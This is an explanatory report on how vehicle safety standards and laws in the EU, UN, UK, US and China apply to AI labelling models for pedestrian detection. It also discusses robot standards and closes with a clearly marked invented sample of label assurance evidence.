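A labelling model is a software tool that uses AI, and ISO says that ISO/PAS 8800 contains no specific guidelines for such tools. Developers can instead use the rules for software tools in ISO 26262, which apply to any program that helps to develop a vehicle's systems. These rules fit compilers and test software better than neural networks, but the questions they require developers to answer are still useful.

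The developer first has to determine whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into a safety-related system or keep the team from noticing one. A labelling model's errors can do both if the model labels both the training set and the test set.

The developer then judges how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or detect the error. If the tool can affect safety, this judgment determines whether it needs qualification, meaning documented evidence that it is suitable for its use.

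| Confidence that the process prevents or detects the error | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Not needed |
| Medium | 2 | Needed |
| Low or unknown | 3 | Needed, often by stricter methods |

The standard gives no percentages for "high" or "medium" confidence, so the developer has to justify the choice for each kind of error. Reviewers can see phantom boxes, which supports at least medium confidence. Omissions are harder to find, and even the better detector in the pedestrian study by Penquitt and colleagues missed 21% of the label errors.

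Confidence is lowest for omissions that follow a pattern. Suppose a labeller omits 2% of pedestrians and 50% of wheelchair users. Its checks find 80% of the missing pedestrians, but only 10% of the missing wheelchair users, because the checking model has the same blind spot:

- pedestrians still without a label = 2% × 20% = 0.4%
- wheelchair users still without a label = 50% × 90% = 45%

The cautious classification follows the dangerous error that the process is least likely to detect, so this labeller belongs at level 3.

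The developer can improve the classification without changing the labeller. If the test set is a gold set with enough wheelchair users, it can serve as the detection measure, but only for groups the developer thought to include.

ISO 26262 lists four ways to qualify a tool: relying on its record in earlier use, evaluating how its supplier developed it, validating it, or developing it under a safety standard. The preferred method depends partly on the vehicle function's safety rating, which runs from A to D and rises with the likely severity of injuries, the time spent in risky situations and the difficulty of avoiding harm. For level 3 tools used on functions rated C or D, ISO 26262 most strongly recommends validation or development under a safety standard. Pedestrian detection in a driverless car could well get such a rating, since no driver can take over.

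General-purpose foundation models are unlikely to have been developed under a vehicle safety standard, so validation is the realistic method. Validating a labeller means comparing its output with a gold set, separately for each class and condition that matters, and testing how it reacts to unusual input, such as images taken through a dirty lens. A good record in earlier use would add little if the supplier has since updated the model, because ISO 26262 ties that evidence to a particular version and a comparable use.

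Validating a compiler aims to show that certain malfunctions do not occur. A labelling model always makes some errors, so its qualification should specify what it may label and under which conditions. For example, a developer might let one version of the model, with one prompt and one confidence threshold, label pedestrians up to 40 metres away by day, and have people label the night scenes. Changing the prompt or threshold would require new evidence, even if the model stayed the same.

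### Laws and approval rules

Unlike the standards above, laws bind companies directly once they apply. Their status in early December 2026 varies.

| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | Evidence an authority could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Adopted in 2024, but not directly applicable to type-approved vehicles | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Records of data management, including labelling |
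| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Manufacturers of fully automated vehicles | The safety concept, an audit of safety management, and tests |
| UN Regulation 185 | Countries can object until the end of January 2027 | Manufacturers seeking approval under it | A safety case, an audit of safety management, and monitoring reports |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted in June 2026 | No company until countries write it into national law | Much the same as Regulation 185 |
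| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024, with the full authorisation scheme planned for 2027 | Companies responsible for self-driving vehicles, and operators | Safety information, before and after authorisation |
| US reporting and recall rules | In force | Manufacturers and operators | Crash reports, defect reports and answers to investigators |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Binding for new vehicle types from July 2027 | Manufacturers of vehicles with conditional or high automation | A company review, a safety dossier and independent tests |

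#### The European Union

Article 10 of the AI Act has the clearest wording on labels. Providers of high-risk AI systems must manage how they prepare data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning". Their datasets must be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. A provider can comply even if some labels are wrong, but would struggle to defend labels that omit a whole class.

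Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars. A manufacturer needs approval from a national authority under separate laws before selling a new type of vehicle in the EU. Article 2 of the Act exempts products covered by those laws from most of its requirements, to avoid a second approval procedure. The Act does require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, into account when writing new vehicle rules for AI safety components. Article 10 could come to apply to cars through those rules, but until then an authority can't refuse to approve a car because it breaches Article 10.

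Fully automated vehicles currently need approval under a regulation the European Commission adopted in 2022, which originally applied to vehicles built in small numbers. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept and management as well as the vehicle's performance, so they can ask about labels when the safety concept depends on them.

#### The United Nations

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules are in two documents because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to the United Nations' notice of 30 July (2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. Global Technical Regulation 26 is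 also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country must then implement it through its own procedures, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

Both documents rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after approval than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. The manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the legal blog Inside Global Tech. If a manufacturer supports this claim with a pedestrian recall of 99%, an assessor can ask who labelled the test set and how many pedestrians the labels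 omit.

Assessors may not know which questions to ask. UNECE's *AI*, a proposal for a UN working group on AI, warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing AI development. In September 2025, WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, submitted its *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) to the experts drafting the driving rules. The working group on AI now has until June 2027 to submit a formal document (UNECE, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

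A UN document on AI in vehicles treats a retrained system as a new version, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. The manufacturer has to validate the system again and release it as a controlled software update. Correcting labels and retraining the student model would therefore trigger a new assessment. This would slow repairs, but it would also give an assessor a chance to ask what changed in the labels.

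#### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act sets a goal that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it does not prescribe how to label data. Authorities can demand information from the company responsible for a vehicle, and a company that withholds or falsifies safety information can commit an offence. A developer that knew its labels omitted wheelchair users would therefore take a legal risk by leaving this out of its application for authorisation.

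In the US, no federal authority has to approve an automated vehicle's safety case before sale. NHTSA mainly acts after vehicles are on sale. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving and must recall vehicles with a safety defect. A wrong label can cause a vehicle defect but is not one in itself. NHTSA can also demand training records in an investigation.

On 31 July 2026, NHTSA invited comments on topics for new guidance, including safety cases and validation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs until July 2027. The guidance could lead more manufacturers to include evidence about labels in their safety cases, though it would not bind them.

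#### China

China's new standard is mandatory, as its "GB" code indicates. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes three layers of assessment: a review of the company's safety capabilities, an audit of its safety dossier, and independent tests in simulation, on a track and on roads. The rules apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, to all types a year later.

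Separate, voluntary standards cover labelling. SHV2X's *汽车驾驶自动化系统通用语料库 第5部分* (2025), an industry standard for driving data, specifies what to annotate, how to annotate it and how to store the results. In November 2026, a Chinese standards committee published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial list. Their subjects include data security, risk assessment and the development of models that drive directly from sensor data. The drafts are open for comment until 10 December and would not be compulsory.

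### Rules for robots

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 to manufacturers who sell machinery, including industrial robots, in the EU. It sets no rules for labels, but if sensor data control an autonomous machine's safety-related operations, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the data and the development, testing and validation processes. Authorities can request this file. An independent body must also assess certain safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this wording includes a model that stops learning before sale.

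The AI Act treats machinery differently from cars. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 10 applies directly to an AI safety component if the machine needs an independent assessment. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so the scope and starting date for robot manufacturers may differ in the current text.

The main industrial robot standards, ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2, are voluntary and were revised in 2025. They cover the robot and the complete installation around it. An assessor could ask for a risk assessment and proof that functions such as emergency stops and speed limits are reliable enough. For driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4 covers the detection of people in the vehicle's path.

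These safety arguments often don't depend on labels. If a certified laser scanner stops the robot when somebody comes too close, a wrong label in the camera system may make the robot drop a box but should not make it hit a person. The labels become safety evidence once a developer replaces the scanner with a learned detector or lets the detector switch the scanner off.

Buyers can also set requirements for data. In the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *高质量数据集需求清单*, a list of datasets wanted for AI development, one entry for robot data specifies no obvious labelling errors and an overall defect rate of 2%. Another entry specifies 99% accuracy. These requests are not legally binding, and such figures mean little without defining what counts as an error and how the data will be sampled.

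### Should regulators check the data or the driving?

The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental organisation with 69 member countries, argues for rules on data in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). It recommends that developers handle training data transparently and verifiably, so that others can identify biases, quality problems and human errors. It also argues that authorities need information about the origin and quality of the data.

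Data checks could help fill gaps in tests of the finished vehicle. The ITF points out that dangerous situations can be too rare to test thoroughly, and that manufacturers can tune a system to scenarios they already know. It cites a comparison of eight pedestrian detectors in which the undetected share was 20% higher for children than for adults. Before the vehicle goes on the road, an auditor can check whether children are missing from the labels. This check matters most when the same machine labelled both the training and test data.

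The best argument for judging the finished system rather than its labels is that a vehicle harms people through its behavior. A second sensor or a separate safety check may make up for poor labels, and a badly designed planner can fail to respond to a detected pedestrian even when the labels are good. Rules for bounding boxes and object classes could also become outdated as developers adopt models that learn more directly from driving.

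William Widen and Philip Koopman apply this reasoning to liability, arguing that courts should hold an automated vehicle's driving to the standard expected of a human driver so an injured person need not find the flaw in the software. US vehicle law also focuses on results, since it defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of performance. But a liability rule that helps injured people after a crash does not show whether a vehicle is safe enough to release. Koopman also led the drafting of UL 4600, which requires much more than a record of good driving.

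A fixed limit on label errors would be easy to enforce, but a dataset could meet it even if all the people it left unlabelled belonged to one vulnerable group. If regulators judge only the system's behaviour, a rare blind spot could stay hidden for a long time while the people the software fails to detect bear the risk.

The UN's safety-case approach avoids both extremes if assessors can see the evidence behind a claim. At a minimum, it would be sensible to require developers to keep the records needed to reconstruct their labels, audit random scenes, report results for vulnerable groups, and use some test labels that do not come from the labelling model. The acceptable error rate could then depend on the vehicle, its speed and its other safeguards.

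### A sample of label evidence

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an object detector and builds an assurance argument. The sample below does something similar on a small scale for the labels of a robotaxi that drives in one city at up to 50 km/h. The robotaxi and all the results are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | When to check again |
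|---|---|---|
| The labelling rules cover every kind of road user the car must react to | A safety engineer from another team compared the prompt with the list of hazards and added mobility scooters | The car enters a new area, or the prompt changes |
| Fewer than 1% of training scenes have an unlabelled road user within 30 metres | Auditors found omissions in 12 of 3,000 random scenes, each from a different drive. In a separate test, they found the omission in 240 of 300 scenes known to have one | The labelling model, prompt or threshold changes |
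| The labels include wheelchair users | Experts labelled scenes near hospitals without seeing the machine's labels. The machine had labelled 392 of 400 wheelchair users by day, but only 83 of 100 at night. People now search all night scenes for omissions | The cameras or the labelling model change |
| The student does not share the labeller's blind spots | On a test set labelled by experts, the student detected 46 of the 50 people whom the labeller had missed | The developer retrains the student |
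| The developer can reconstruct the labels | An engineer reproduced the labels for 100 old scenes from the archived model, prompt and settings | The supplier withdraws or replaces the model |

The claim of fewer than 1% needs a correction for omissions that the auditors overlooked. The 95% interval for 12 scenes in 3,000 runs from 0.2% to 0.7%. The auditors caught 80% of the known omissions, with an interval from 75% to 84%. Even the least favourable combination supports the claim:

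- highest plausible rate = 0.70% / 0.75 ≈ 0.93%

An assessor should look closely at the night result, then ask how many omissions remain after the additional search and whether the student now detects wheelchair users at night.
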